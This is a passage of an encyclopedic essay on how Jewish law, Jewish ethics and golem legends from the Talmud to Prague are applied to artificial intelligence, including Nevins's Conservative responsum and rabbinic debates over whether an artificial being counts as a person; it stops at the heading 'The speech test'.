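# Jewish law, Jewish ethics and the golem applied to artificial intelligence

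## Jewish law, its sources and who decides it

Jewish law, in Hebrew *halakhah*, is the set of rules that observant Jews treat as binding and the practice of deriving new rulings from older texts. It covers prayer, food and the Sabbath, as well as contracts, damages, slander and killing in self-defense. The English word "law" is an imperfect translation. Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who wrote the Conservative movement's ruling on artificial intelligence (AI), describes halakhah as a devotional form of walking with God, with moral and spiritual goals beyond what most legal systems demand.

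Some rabbis, philosophers and engineers now use this tradition to judge what machines and their makers may do. Others see it as a model for how AI developers might specify in advance what a system should do in situations nobody has listed.

Most of the current debate concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce the next words of a conversation or document. An AI agent is a system that also takes actions, through software tools or through machines such as cars. In law, by contrast, an agent is a person appointed by someone else, whose act counts as the appointer's own. A behavior specification is a developer's document, or set of rules and cases, stating how its AI system should behave. Developers can train a system toward such standards in several ways. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares this work with theories of legal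 reasoning, covers training on human preferences, Constitutional AI (training against a written list of principles) and reasoning from cases.

### The layers of the law

The oldest layer of Jewish law is the Torah, the five books of Moses, in which tradition counts 613 commandments. The rabbis also passed down an oral law, and around 200 CE they compiled much of it as the Mishnah, a terse collection of rulings that often names the rabbis on each side of a disagreement. Putting oral law into writing was controversial. The Jewish Chronicle's *Helping hand or bad tutor?* covers a debate on AI and study in which Rabbi Harris Bor recalled an ancient saying that those who write the laws down are like people who burn the Torah.

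Later generations debated the Mishnah line by line, and the Talmud is the record of those debates. There are two Talmuds, one from the land of Israel and a larger one from Babylonia, which editors compiled between about the fifth and eighth centuries. "Talmud" alone means the Babylonian one. It is hard to take a ruling from it because its arguments digress and many end without a decision.

Medieval commentators, above all Rashi in eleventh-century France, explained the text, while codifiers extracted its rules. Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and physician, arranged the whole of Jewish law by subject in his *Mishneh Torah*, mostly leaving out the debates behind it. The *Shulḥan Arukh* ("Set Table") became the standard code. Joseph Karo published it in 1565, and Moses Isserles added the customs of central and eastern Europe. Rabbis still classify rulings by its four parts. Nevins's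 AI ruling is numbered HM 182 after chapter 182 of *Ḥoshen Mishpat*, the part on money, business and public responsibility. The laws of agency begin in that chapter.

The newest layer of Jewish law consists of responsa, which are rabbis' written, reasoned answers to questions people ask them. The law usually comes to cover new technology through these answers.

In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) follows one rule through all of these layers. A verse in Numbers on setting aside tithes contains the seemingly unneeded words "even you". In the Talmud, Rabbi Yannai reads them as permission to use an agent, provided that the agent, like the farmer, belongs to the covenant, meaning that he is a Jew. Maimonides's code turns this reading into a flat rule that a non-Jew cannot separate tithes on a Jew's behalf. Some six centuries later, Rabbi Moshe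 Sofer (1762–1839) considered a commercial case in which a gentile agent had led an animal away to acquire it for a Jew. He held that the act could count, because gentile law had a similar form of agency. A traditional rabbi would not claim the power to overrule the Talmud, and Sofer instead explained how his case differed from the earlier one and why the difference mattered.

### Kinds of rule

The Talmud mixes law with *aggadah*, its non-legal material, which includes stories, ethics and theology. Aggadah is not binding in the way a legal rule is. This matters for AI because the text that writers on the subject cite most often, a report that the sage Rava created a man, is aggadah.

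Yitzhak Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, discusses Rabbi Asher Weiss, a leading Haredi (strictly Orthodox) authority who denies that science could ever create life. Weiss relies partly on a midrash (rabbinic commentary on Scripture) that says all the people in the world together could not put a soul into a gnat. Grossman concedes that the midrash seems to mean just that, but answers that one can hardly derive authoritative theology from a single midrashic passage.

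Narrative can still inform legal argument, though. Nadav Berman (2020), in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from the Genesis account of God creating human beings in the divine image. He connects it to the Mishnah's statement that destroying one life is like destroying all of humanity, and so to the ban on unjustified killing. David Zvi Kalman (2024), in *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI*, goes further and argues that aggadah should come first. He writes that Jewish leaders have no agreed moral attitude to AI, and that without one, clever legal answers can hide the principle at stake. Over the last century, rabbis have handled new technology very differently in Sabbath law and dietary law, and he thinks the likely reason is that people agree on the purpose of the Sabbath but not on that of keeping kosher. Kalman makes a good case for starting with aggadah,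 but in practice a story does not provide a ruling, and he himself grants that halakhah attracts people because it gives clear answers.

Rabbis distinguish biblical rules, which they trace to the Torah, from rabbinic rules, which the sages enacted on their own authority, often to keep people from breaking a biblical rule. Grossman quotes the Talmudic sage Abaye, who sorted Sabbath acts into those that carry the death penalty, those that carry no biblical penalty but that the rabbis forbid, and those that anyone may do from the outset. According to Nevins, only the need to save a life can override a biblical ban on Sabbath labor, while a concern such as human dignity may outweigh a rabbinic ban. Much of the argument over using machines on the Sabbath is therefore about which category an act belongs to.

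"Exempt" in a halakhic text does not mean "permitted", because courts cannot penalize every wrong. The Talmud has a standard phrase for a person who is exempt under human law but liable under the laws of Heaven: he owes a debt that no judge can make him pay. Maimonides makes a similar distinction in a passage that Nevins cites. Anyone may kill a pursuer who is about to commit murder, but a rescuer who kills the pursuer when he could have stopped him by wounding him is a shedder of blood who deserves death, although the court does not execute him.

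Nevins remarks that police-style enforcement of halakhic rulings is quite rare, even in Israel. For most observant Jews, a ruling's force comes from their own acceptance of the law and from the community around them.

### Who is obligated

A commandment (*mitzvah*) applies to particular people. Someone who is obligated does wrong by neglecting it, and their performance of it counts. Nevins describes the fully obligated person of classical rabbinic law, the *bar ḥiyuva*, as a Jew who is adult, free, male, educated, and physically and mentally able. Women, children and others were obligated to varying degrees. Most of the system did not apply to non-Jews, though the rabbis held that seven basic laws, the Noahide laws, bind all of humanity. Liberal movements have changed parts of this system. Reform Judaism, for example, rejects every distinction between the ritual roles of men and women.

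The tithing case shows how the scheme applies in practice. A gentile could not act for the farmer because the gentile had no duty to tithe, though Rabbi Yannai did not doubt that he could measure out the grain correctly. By the same logic, competence alone would not qualify a robot to perform a ritual act.

Punishment is a related difficulty. Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025) reprints a passage in which Nevins observes that machines cannot refuse an order within their operating limits. He writes that whipping an autonomous vehicle would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for "stealing" a goat. Jewish law still has detailed rules about animals and courtyards, because the people who own or use them have duties. Anyone applying halakhah to a machine has to identify the person with those duties, who in the case of AI may be the user, the owner or the company that built it.

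### Who decides

Judaism has had no supreme court since the Sanhedrin, the high court of antiquity, ceased to function. Rabbinic texts preserve disputes and contain rules for settling them, including majority rule, but no body today applies those rules for all Jews. Someone with a question asks a rabbi, and the answer binds the person who asked. A rabbi may also be the *mara d'atra*, the local authority whose rulings guide a whole congregation.

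Halakhah also recognizes some state law. Under the Talmudic principle *dina de-malkhuta dina*, "the law of the kingdom is law", which Berman cites, it accepts non-Jewish political norms that do not violate the Noahide laws. Berman notes that rabbis disagree about how far the principle extends, including whether it covers international law.

Orthodox Jews hold halakhah to be binding and of divine origin. For practical rulings they look to unelected rabbis called decisors. In the traditional view, according to Scribe Quarterly, a rabbi gains authority through his teachers and demonstrated skill. Large organizations have influence but no final say. When the Orthodox Union, a major American body, released an AI app for Torah study in March 2026, Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University's rabbinical school publicly criticized it, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish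 leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). He said that AI should not resolve rabbinic debates and wondered what the app was for, since the Orthodox Union itself advised people not to rely on it for practical rulings.

Haredi communities follow their own senior rabbis closely, and a ban from one of them can carry real social weight among his followers, but not outside the community. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a January meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where elders of four Hasidic dynasties and other Haredi leaders planned a communal fast over AI and discussed how to keep it out of schools and homes. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempt and argued that the tools have kosher uses.

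It is hard to know how closely even a community's own members follow a ban. The Skver Hasidim forbade AI after ChatGPT appeared, calling it a window to heresy. Yet NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* cites an informal 2025 poll of American Haredim by the scholar Ruth Tsuria. In it, 94% of respondents used AI at least weekly, and two thirds had asked it halakhic questions. The poll may well have over-sampled people who are comfortable online, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

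Conservative Judaism, also called Masorti, treats halakhah as binding but developing through history. Its Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has twenty-five voting rabbis. A paper that receives at least six votes becomes an official position of the Rabbinical Assembly, the movement's association of rabbis. Dissenting opinions are kept on file but have no official status. A local rabbi may weigh the committee's positions and decide otherwise.

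Because the threshold is so low, contradictory papers can both pass. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that in December 2006 the committee both opened ordination to gay men and lesbians and upheld the existing ban. Two other papers, which would have removed every barrier to homosexual activity, won seven votes each but failed because, according to JTA, they counted as *takanot* (new legislation), which require an absolute majority. Four members resigned from the committee in protest.

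Reform Judaism does not regard the conclusions of halakhah as binding. The Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR) has had a responsa committee since 1906, and its answers are advice. A Reform responsum can still look much like any other. CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* answers a rabbi who wrote poems for services with AI and asked whether he could take the credit. It supports its main point with a footnote citing the Talmud, Maimonides, the Shulḥan Arukh and two later codes.

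The difference shows when the sources conflict with a modern conscience. In an account from a 2001 guide to Reform practice, reprinted in My Jewish Learning's *Reform Judaism & Halakhah*, Reform authors reserve the right to revive a long-abandoned minority view, or to reject even the most liberal reading of the texts if it conflicts with their moral commitments. The Reform rabbi Peter Knobel called a Reform position "an authority but not in authority", meaning that it holds only as far as it convinces people.

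### The literature on AI

Nevins was dean of the rabbinical school at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York when he wrote his responsum. The committee approved it on June 19, 2019, by a vote of eighteen to none, with no abstentions. The responsum addresses whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as Sabbath labor, whether autonomous systems may make life-or-death decisions, and whether a robot could perform a commandment or count as a person. Nevins broadly concludes that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death. The vote makes the responsum an official Conservative position, but it does not bind Orthodox Jews, and a Conservative rabbi may still rule differently.

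Nevins wrote that halakhic authorities had so far shown "negligible engagement" with machine ethics. He noted that a standard academic volume on robot ethics had twenty-two chapters, including one from a Buddhist perspective but none from a Jewish one. A year later, Berman wrote that Jewish law and its scholars were hardly keeping pace with technology. But Kalman points out that Norman Lamm, a leading American rabbi, and Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and pioneer of computer science, were writing about artificial life in the 1960s. He counts at least a dozen journal articles since, though he complains that their authors seldom read one another. Both accounts can be true, because an article can explore a question without ruling on it.

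Grossman, whose 2024 survey appeared in the Orthodox journal *Ḥakirah*, has served as a judge on rabbinical courts and teaches at an institute for advanced Talmud study near Washington. He asked whether humans can create artificial general intelligence or synthetic organisms, whether they should, and what halakhic status the results would have, then discussed self-driving cars and other "smart" devices. He too knew of no large rabbinic literature on the subject. He singled out Nevins's responsum as thoughtful and comprehensive, with the word "Conservative" in brackets after the name; an Orthodox scholar can learn from a Conservative responsum without treating it as a ruling.

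Mois Navon is an Israeli rabbi and engineer who worked on chips for the driver-assistance company Mobileye. He writes philosophical papers on whether anyone should build a conscious robot and what its owner would owe it. The papers make ethical arguments that draw on Jewish sources, and they have no legal authority.

Much of the later writing is about chatbots. The Torah journal *Techumin* has published two articles on whether AI could serve as a halakhic authority. According to Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, they disagree about the future but agree that nobody should rely on AI for rulings now. The HalachaBench project gave seventeen models sixty questions from the Israeli Chief Rabbinate's ordination examinations, and the best scored about 80 out of 100, according to preliminary findings in Green Prophet's *Can AI be your new rabbi?* (2026). In April 2026, rabbis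 and other clergy met representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI at the first gathering of the Faith-AI Covenant initiative.

Academic authors have also begun to borrow the method of Jewish law without applying the law itself. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) takes from the Talmud a way of protecting beings whose status is uncertain, but it states that it is not applying Talmudic law and claims no religious authority for the result. Formal rulings on AI remain scarcer. None of the twenty newest papers on the Rabbinical Assembly's list, all from 2025 and 2026, is about AI. Their topics include cultured chicken, organ donation and ethical investing.

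## The golem in the Talmud and in legend

A golem is a being in human form that a person makes from lifeless matter. Writers on Judaism and AI often begin with the most famous example, the clay giant that Rabbi Judah Loew supposedly made in sixteenth-century Prague to protect the Jews. That story developed only in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The earliest source is a few lines of the Talmud, in which the creature neither protects nor threatens anyone.

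### Rava's man and the calf

The Talmudic passage is in tractate Sanhedrin, on page 65b, in a discussion of forbidden magic. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He cites a verse in Isaiah about sins that separate people from God, which implies that someone without sins would face no such barrier. Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. In the translation in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira then says, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The passage then describes two scholars, Ḥanina and Oshaya, who study the "Book of Creation" every Sabbath eve, create a one-third-grown calf, and eat it.

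The story of the man is twenty-three Aramaic words long, as Charles Rubin notes in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (The New Atlantis, 2013). It contains no motive for making or destroying the man, and no open criticism of Rava. Translators have filled some of the gaps. The word "golem" is not in the passage, but the English text in Sefaria's *Robot* has Rava create "a golem, using forces of sanctity". Jeremy Dauber's *Three Golems I Have Known* (2023) quotes a version in which Zeira calls the man a creature "of the magicians" instead of a colleague's work, which sounds much more like an accusation.

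Rubin takes the man's silence to mean that either Rava was not righteous enough or the righteous can do less than he boasted. The calf fits this reading less well, since nothing seems to be wrong with it.

The word "golem" comes from Psalm 139, the only place it appears in the Bible. There it means something unformed, perhaps an embryo. Elsewhere in Sanhedrin, the rabbis use it for Adam at the stage when God had kneaded his dust into a shapeless mass. Jewish writers applied it to an artificial man only later.

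### Letters and divine names

*Sefer Yetzirah*, Hebrew for "Book of Creation", is an ancient and obscure work about how God made the world. In the passage reproduced in Sefaria's *The Golem*, God engraves, weighs and combines the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet and forms the soul of everything from them. Medieval readers concluded that a person who mastered the combinations could also create.

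Some later legends differ from the Talmud about the purpose of creating living beings. At the start of the twelfth century, Judah ben Barzillai ended his commentary on Sefer Yetzirah with legends in which sages create them purely as an act of contemplation. Ḥanina and Oshaya, in the Talmud, made a calf every week and ate it, but according to Jewish Virtual Library, the sages in these legends forgot everything they had learned when they wanted to eat theirs.

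Making a golem became a mystical ritual among the Ḥasidei Ashkenaz, German pietists of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Dauber quotes instructions from a thirteenth-century commentary that its writer passed off as the work of Saadia Gaon, a much earlier scholar. The maker kneads a figure from virgin earth, buries it and draws a circle around it. He then walks around the circle 442 times, reciting one of 221 alphabets on each round. The creature rises alive if he walks forward, but sinks into the ground and dies if he walks backward and recites the alphabets in reverse. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, other recipes include warnings that small errors can have grave consequences.

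The medieval golem was not a servant. Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern study of Jewish mysticism, held that it returned to dust as soon as the mystic had created it, because its purpose was "purely psychic" (quoted in *Brave New Golems*, Jewish Review of Books). Moshe Idel, whose 1990 study is the fullest treatment of the texts, also found that the overwhelming majority of them mention no practical use. Most golems also could not speak. According to a 1560 prayer book excerpted on Sefaria, a person may know how to make a creature, but only God can give it speech.

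In one of the rare accounts of a golem that speaks, the prophet Jeremiah makes the golem, and it rebukes him for imitating God, since people will now say that there is no God but Jeremiah. He accepts the rebuke and concludes that one should study how to make a golem in order to understand it, not to do it.

In later tales, the maker often writes *emet*, "truth", on the golem's forehead. He stops the creature by rubbing out the first letter, aleph, which leaves *met*, "dead".

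### Elijah of Chelm

A golem that works and becomes dangerous appears in stories about Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583. Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, reported one of them in a 1674 letter. He wrote that, according to Polish Jews, Elijah had made a golem to do housework and had written *emet* on its forehead. It kept growing until he could no longer reach the word, so he ordered it to take off its boots. When it bent down, he erased the word's first letter. The golem turned back into clay, fell on him and crushed him.

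Elijah's descendants told a milder version. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi mentioned his ancestor's golem in a responsum on whether such a being could count toward the quorum for public prayer. Dauber credits Ashkenazi with the fuller tale, in which Elijah fears that the growing creature will cause havoc and tears the parchment bearing God's name from its forehead. The golem scratches his face as it collapses. The detail of the scratch seems to come from Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, who wrote in 1748 that he had heard the story from his father. Either way, the story reached print through the family, generations after Elijah's death.

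The danger in both versions is growth. Arnold's golem never disobeys or misunderstands an order, and it bends down when Elijah tells it to.

### The Prague golem

Judah Loew, also known by the acronym Maharal, died in 1609 and left a large body of theology. It does not mention a golem. Neither do his epitaph, the chronicle of his contemporary David Gans or the first substantial biography of him, published in 1745. Shnayer Leiman (2010), in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, adds witnesses who had good reason to mention it:

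- Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, defending Judaism in 1615 with the encouragement of scholars in Prague, wrote that Jews had been unable to make golems from clay since Talmudic times. The golems of his own day, he joked, were born from their mothers' bodies.
- Yedidiah Weil, a Talmudist born in Prague, listed famous recent golems in a sermon of 1780. He named those of Elijah of Chelm and of Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439, but not Loew's.
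- Saul Berlin, writing in 1784, knew a legend in which Loew brought Prague Castle down from heaven. When he wanted an example of a golem, he named a different rabbi.

Aufhausen was writing to rebut a charge of sorcery, so his denial deserves less weight than the other two. Leiman suggests that storytellers in Prague moved the legend from Kara, whom few people remembered by 1800, to Loew, whose books printers had begun to reissue.

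Scholars have moved back the date of the first known Prague version. Leiman's earlier study, *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (2004), gave 1837, but by 2010 he knew of a text from 1836. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the story to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn. People may have told it aloud some decades earlier, but the gap after Loew's death is still more than two centuries.

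In these early versions the golem fetches water and chops wood, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. The golem as heroic defender of the ghetto comes from Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who published *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal* in 1909. Rosenberg presented the book as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law, from a manuscript in the "Royal Library in Metz". Leiman found no trace of such a library outside Rosenberg's publications. Rosenberg added the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, as the reason for making the golem. He also supplied exact dates for its creation in 1580 and its destruction in 1590, and gave Loew an opponent, Cardinal Johann Sylvester, who never existed. He took the plot of a 1913 sequel from a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, which is why a thief in 1590 tells Loew that he copied some jewels using a small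 camera.

Leiman does not think Rosenberg meant to defraud anyone. A biographical sketch from 1931, written by Rosenberg or with his help, lists both books under folk literature. But many readers took them as history, and some still do. A contributor to a rabbinic journal cited the phrase "it is not possible to relate" in Loew's epitaph as proof of the golem. Leiman pointed out that the phrase refers to Loew's good deeds.

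### Scholem and Wiener

On June 17, 1965, Scholem spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He had proposed naming it Golem Aleph, or "Golem One", and the mathematician in charge, Chaim Pekeris, had agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain why. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed* reports that the machine was for scientific calculation, could plot ocean tides and had cost $800,000.

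The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* summarizes Scholem's address, which was partly a joke. Scholem observed that the old golem ran on twenty-two letters and the new one, a computer, needed only two symbols, zero and one, which the old kabbalists would have welcomed. The computer was powered by electricity instead of God's name, and computers would shrink, whereas the Prague golem grew. He doubted that Loew's golem could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able to learn. He said to both the machine and its maker, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

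Scholem knew how late his material was, having dismissed the library in Metz as a fiction some forty years earlier. But in Rehovot he told the popular tale, in which Loew forgets one Friday to put the golem to rest for the Sabbath, and it goes on a rampage until Loew tears the name from its mouth.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had published *God and Golem, Inc.* the year before. Rubin finds that the golem plays a minuscule part in the book, despite its title. Wiener illustrated the dangers of machines with stories such as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm grants a couple's wish for money through their son's death.

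### What the texts support

Modern writers use the golem to argue that people are allowed to make such beings, that a servant who takes orders literally does harm by obeying, and that a maker must keep a way to stop what he has made. The evidence is stronger for some of these lessons than for others.

The case for permission to create rests mainly on the Talmud, where Rava links creation with righteousness and two scholars create a Sabbath meal. Rabbi Byron Sherwin's *Golems Among Us* (2004) builds on this in a largely favorable treatment of biotechnology that presents human beings as God's partners in creation. Rubin traced that phrase to a Talmudic passage about a judge who gives a perfectly true verdict, whom Scripture treats as if he had become God's partner. The passage has no obvious connection with technology. Rubin also objects that the golem makers of tradition were people of extraordinary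 piety and discipline, while engineers are not required to have any religious training. Jeremiah's story points toward restraint even for a prophet. The sources therefore show admiration for a few exceptional makers but do not give people a general license to create.

The idea of the golem as a literal-minded servant has the weakest support in the sources. Rava's man receives no task, the medieval mystics wanted no servant, and Elijah's golem simply grows. Rubin finds a literal-minded golem in Rosenberg's book, but only a hint that it escapes control, and Leiman notes that it never kills anyone. *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, in the Atlanta Jewish Times, uses a golem without common sense to illustrate the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people intend. This teaches the problem clearly, but Wiener's examples of the broom and the monkey's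 paw fit it better than any early golem text does.

Stopping the creature is a much older theme. Zeira sends the man back to dust, the medieval maker walks backward, and Elijah removes the word or the name. Zeira, however, was not the maker and faced no danger. In the medieval ritual, too, returning the figure to earth was part of the exercise. Readers can easily read the later lesson back into the Talmudic passage. For example, Rabbi Gil Student's Jewish Link article *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025) describes Zeira as creating the golem that he destroys.

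Among these older accounts, only the Chelm tale makes stopping the golem a matter of safety, as the popular Prague story does later. The Chelm tale's details are the most useful in the tradition for thinking about AI. Elijah had a reliable way to turn the golem off, but it was on the golem's forehead, which rose out of his reach as the golem grew. He needed a trick to reach it, and he was hurt even though the trick worked. For writers who ask whether people could switch off an AI system as Loew did, Elijah's story is a better comparison, and it was written down at least 160 years before Loew's.

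### Whether the golem is a good analogy

Some Jewish writers on AI think the golem gets too much attention. Kalman calls its usefulness as a stand-in for AI "debatable" and prefers to compare AI to a child, which grows in power and copies its parents to a fault. Judaism has extensive material on parents and children, and the comparison stresses a long-term duty of care. It also limits what a maker may do, since a parent may not destroy a disappointing child. But whether an AI system deserves that protection is disputed, and Kalman's analogy assumes that it does, while the golem leaves the question open.

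The golem is little help with liability. The only person hurt in the Chelm tale is the golem's maker, so the tale offers no guidance on compensating a stranger. Jewish law has detailed rules on that subject, which cover damage caused by oxen, fires and pits.

Student shares the frustration. He complains that much Jewish discussion of AI begins and often ends with the golem's legal status, although nobody alive has seen a golem and the arguments come from aggadic passages that one need not take literally. He still defends the subject because it forces people to ask how they should live alongside beings that fit no existing legal category. If no rules applied to such beings, it might seem permissible to lie to them, rob them or kill them, and he finds that hard to accept. He considers the analogy incomplete but useful for asking the right questions. This is a reasonable defense of starting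 with the golem, provided that nobody mistakes Rosenberg's novel for ancient authority.

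## Whether an artificial being counts as a person

The golem entered Jewish law when Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether one could count toward a *minyan*, the quorum of ten Jews required for some parts of the public service, such as Kaddish. Ashkenazi served as chief rabbi of Amsterdam, and most writers call him Hakham Tzvi, from a title he acquired while studying among Sephardic Jews. According to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025), he wrote in 1712, when mechanical devices fascinated Jews and non-Jews. His one-paragraph answer is number 93 in his collected responsa, and much of the later debate about artificial persons consists of replies to it.

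### Hakham Tzvi's argument

Hakham Tzvi first gives a reason not to count a golem toward the ten needed for a minyan, the quorum for communal prayer. The requirement of ten rests on a verse in which God asks to be sanctified among the children of Israel, and a golem has no Israelite parents.

Hakham Tzvi counters this with a Talmudic saying that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent. The proof is a verse that attributes five sons to King Saul's daughter Michal, although her sister Merab bore them and Michal only raised them. He reasons that a golem is the handiwork of righteous people, whose works are their offspring, so it might belong to Israel.

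Grossman calls this use of the saying radical. Rabbis give the saying some legal effect, since the word "son" in a contract can include an adopted son. But when the nineteenth-century rabbi Shlomo Kluger suggested that raising an orphan might fulfill the commandment to have children, he admitted that an orphan was not the same as an actual child.

Hakham Tzvi concludes that an artificial man cannot count toward a minyan. He reasons from Rabbi Zeira's treatment of a man Rava had created, whom Zeira returned to dust, which amounts to killing him. If the man could have counted toward a minyan, he would have been useful, and Zeira would not have destroyed him.

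A pious sage would not kill a person merely for being useless, so Hakham Tzvi also has to show that the killing was not murder. He turns to Genesis 9:6, usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." The Hebrew has no commas, and the word *ba-adam* can mean "in man" as well as "by man". The rabbis of the Talmud therefore also read the verse as a law against shedding the blood of "a man within a man", whom they identified as a fetus, and concluded that abortion is a capital crime under the Noahide laws. Hakham Tzvi uses the same reading to limit murder to the killing of someone who formed in a mother's womb. Rava's man did not form in a womb, so Zeira was free to destroy him.

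Hakham Tzvi clears Zeira of murder because the golem did not come from a womb, but he infers from its supposed uselessness that it cannot count in a minyan. Grossman points out that he never explains why a golem fails to count, and so leaves open whether it is a non-Jew or not human at all. Yosie Levine's biography of Hakham Tzvi, as quoted in Jewish Journal, goes further than the responsum in saying that no artificial life form can be a human life unless it comes from a human womb. The Orthodox scholar J. David Bleich (2019), in an article on cloning first published in 1998, notes that Hakham Tzvi needed the verse only because he was assuming, at least provisionally, that the golem was human. In a later addendum, Hakham Tzvi cited the sixteenth-century kabbalist Moses Cordovero, who held that such a creature has no soul of any grade, only "mere life".

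Later authorities disputed Hakham Tzvi's reading of Genesis. Rabbi Gershon Ḥanokh Leiner of Radzyn (1839–1891) objected that Adam had no mother either, so on this reading anyone could have murdered him with impunity. Bleich argues that the Talmudic reading extends the ban on murder to cover even a man within a man, and that Hakham Tzvi mistakes this extension for a limit. Rabbi Asher Weiss found no precedent for the limit in earlier rabbinic literature. A few later rabbis repeated the limit, but Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, treats it as an anomaly.

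The argument from usefulness is not much stronger. Rabbi Ḥaim Yosef David Azulai (1724–1806) suggested that Zeira may have destroyed the created man out of fear that it would do harm. People destroy dangerous things even when they are useful, so Zeira's act does not prove that the man was no use for prayer.

### Emden and Zadok ha-Kohen

Jacob Emden, Hakham Tzvi's son, could not see why his father had been in doubt. In his own responsum (*She'elat Ya'avetz* 2:82), he starts from the deaf-mute, the mentally incompetent and the minor, whom the Talmud groups together. They are Jews, killing them is murder, and they have at least some understanding, yet none of them counts toward a minyan. Emden argues that Rava's man must rank below them because he had no understanding at all, since he did not answer when Zeira spoke to him.

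Emden then considers whether the man could hear, since the law treats a person who hears but cannot speak as fully competent. Rava had sent the man to Zeira, which suggests that the man could hear an order. Emden replies that a being with real hearing would also have been able to speak, so the man must have followed gestures, as a dog does when trained to carry things to someone. He concludes that a golem is an animal in human form, like the calf in the same Talmudic passage, and that killing it is no offense.

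Emden's comparison depends on an old presumption that deaf people who cannot speak lack intelligence. According to Grossman, halakhists have debated since the nineteenth century whether that presumption still holds, given modern teaching methods and the evident intelligence of deaf people.

Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master, also rejected the comparison, in a journal of ideas that came to him in dreams. He thought that a person deaf from birth misses the instruction through which intelligence develops, whereas Rava's man came into being as an adult and might have been fully intelligent even though he could not hear or speak. Like Azulai, Zadok suspected that Zeira destroyed the man for fear of what he would do as he grew. According to Bleich, in a passage on Sefaria, Zadok concluded that the story offers no evidence that a golem is not human.

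Zadok still excludes the golem from the minyan, because it is not obliged to keep the commandments. God addresses the commandments to the children of Israel, and Zadok holds that they do not apply to a being that has no soul to survive death and receive reward or punishment. The rule about agents and tithes follows the same logic.

Bleich and Grossman disagree about the status Zadok gives the golem. According to Bleich, Zadok holds that it is human in every sense and, curiously, even seems to accept it as a Jew. Grossman thinks Zadok gives it the status of a non-Jewish human. Zadok believed that only Jews have the kind of soul that produces true speech, and he compared the speech of everyone else to the chirping of birds. His explanation of the golem's silence depends on this ranking of peoples, but a modern writer can use his point about obligation without accepting either.

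### Candidate criteria

Jewish law accepts a child of human parents as human even if the child lacks human form or intelligence. In the 1977 article *Human Identity*, Rosenfeld (2019) asks whether an intelligent being without human form or human parents, such as a golem or a computer, could also be human.

In 2003, John Loike and Rabbi Moshe Tendler proposed three tests for whether a being is human, and passing any one is enough. The being must have formed within or been born from a human, show moral intelligence, or be able to have children with a human. Navon reports that they accept a clone as human even if it develops entirely in an incubator, as long as its cells came from a human. They therefore accept biological descent in place of a womb.

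Some authorities consider how the being came to exist. Joseph Rosen (1858–1936) denied human status to anything that people create by miracle, including Rava's man. The medieval commentator Menachem Meiri did not apply such rules to things people make by natural means, which would include computers. Weiss, writing about laboratory-grown meat, considers the method of creation irrelevant. Yet birth can matter for one law and not for another. Zadok ruled that a calf created through Sefer Yetzirah could not be sacrificed because the relevant verse begins "When an ox or a sheep or a goat is born". Since the ruling depends on that wording, it is not evidence about the calf's inner life.

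Samuel Eidels, the sixteenth-century commentator known as Maharsha, thought the being Rava made lacked a human soul, which Rava had no power to create. Leiner thought a perfectly righteous person could make a genuine human being, who would count toward a minyan "and for all matters". In his view, a created being's humanity depends on the holiness of its maker.

Free choice has long been considered a mark of humanity, and the philosopher Gersonides (1288–1344) thought it inseparable from intelligence. Grossman infers that Gersonides would think a truly intelligent machine had free choice, though perhaps not human passions.

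The table applies each criterion to Rava's man, to a cloned human and to a present-day language model.

| Criterion | Golem | Cloned human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth from a woman | No | Yes, if a woman carries the child; disputed for an incubator | No |
| Speech | No | Yes | Yes, unless speech must express a soul |
| Understanding | No for Emden; possible for Zadok | Yes | Disputed |
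| Soul | No for Maharsha and Cordovero | Yes | No for Nevins |
| Free choice | Depends on understanding, for Gersonides | Yes | Depends on understanding, for Gersonides |
| Being obligated | No | Yes, as for other people | No |

A clone's personhood is in doubt only if the clone grew outside the womb, and then only for someone who accepts Hakham Tzvi's reading of Genesis. A language model is a harder case because it speaks fluently, but people disagree about whether it understands anything.

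### The speech test

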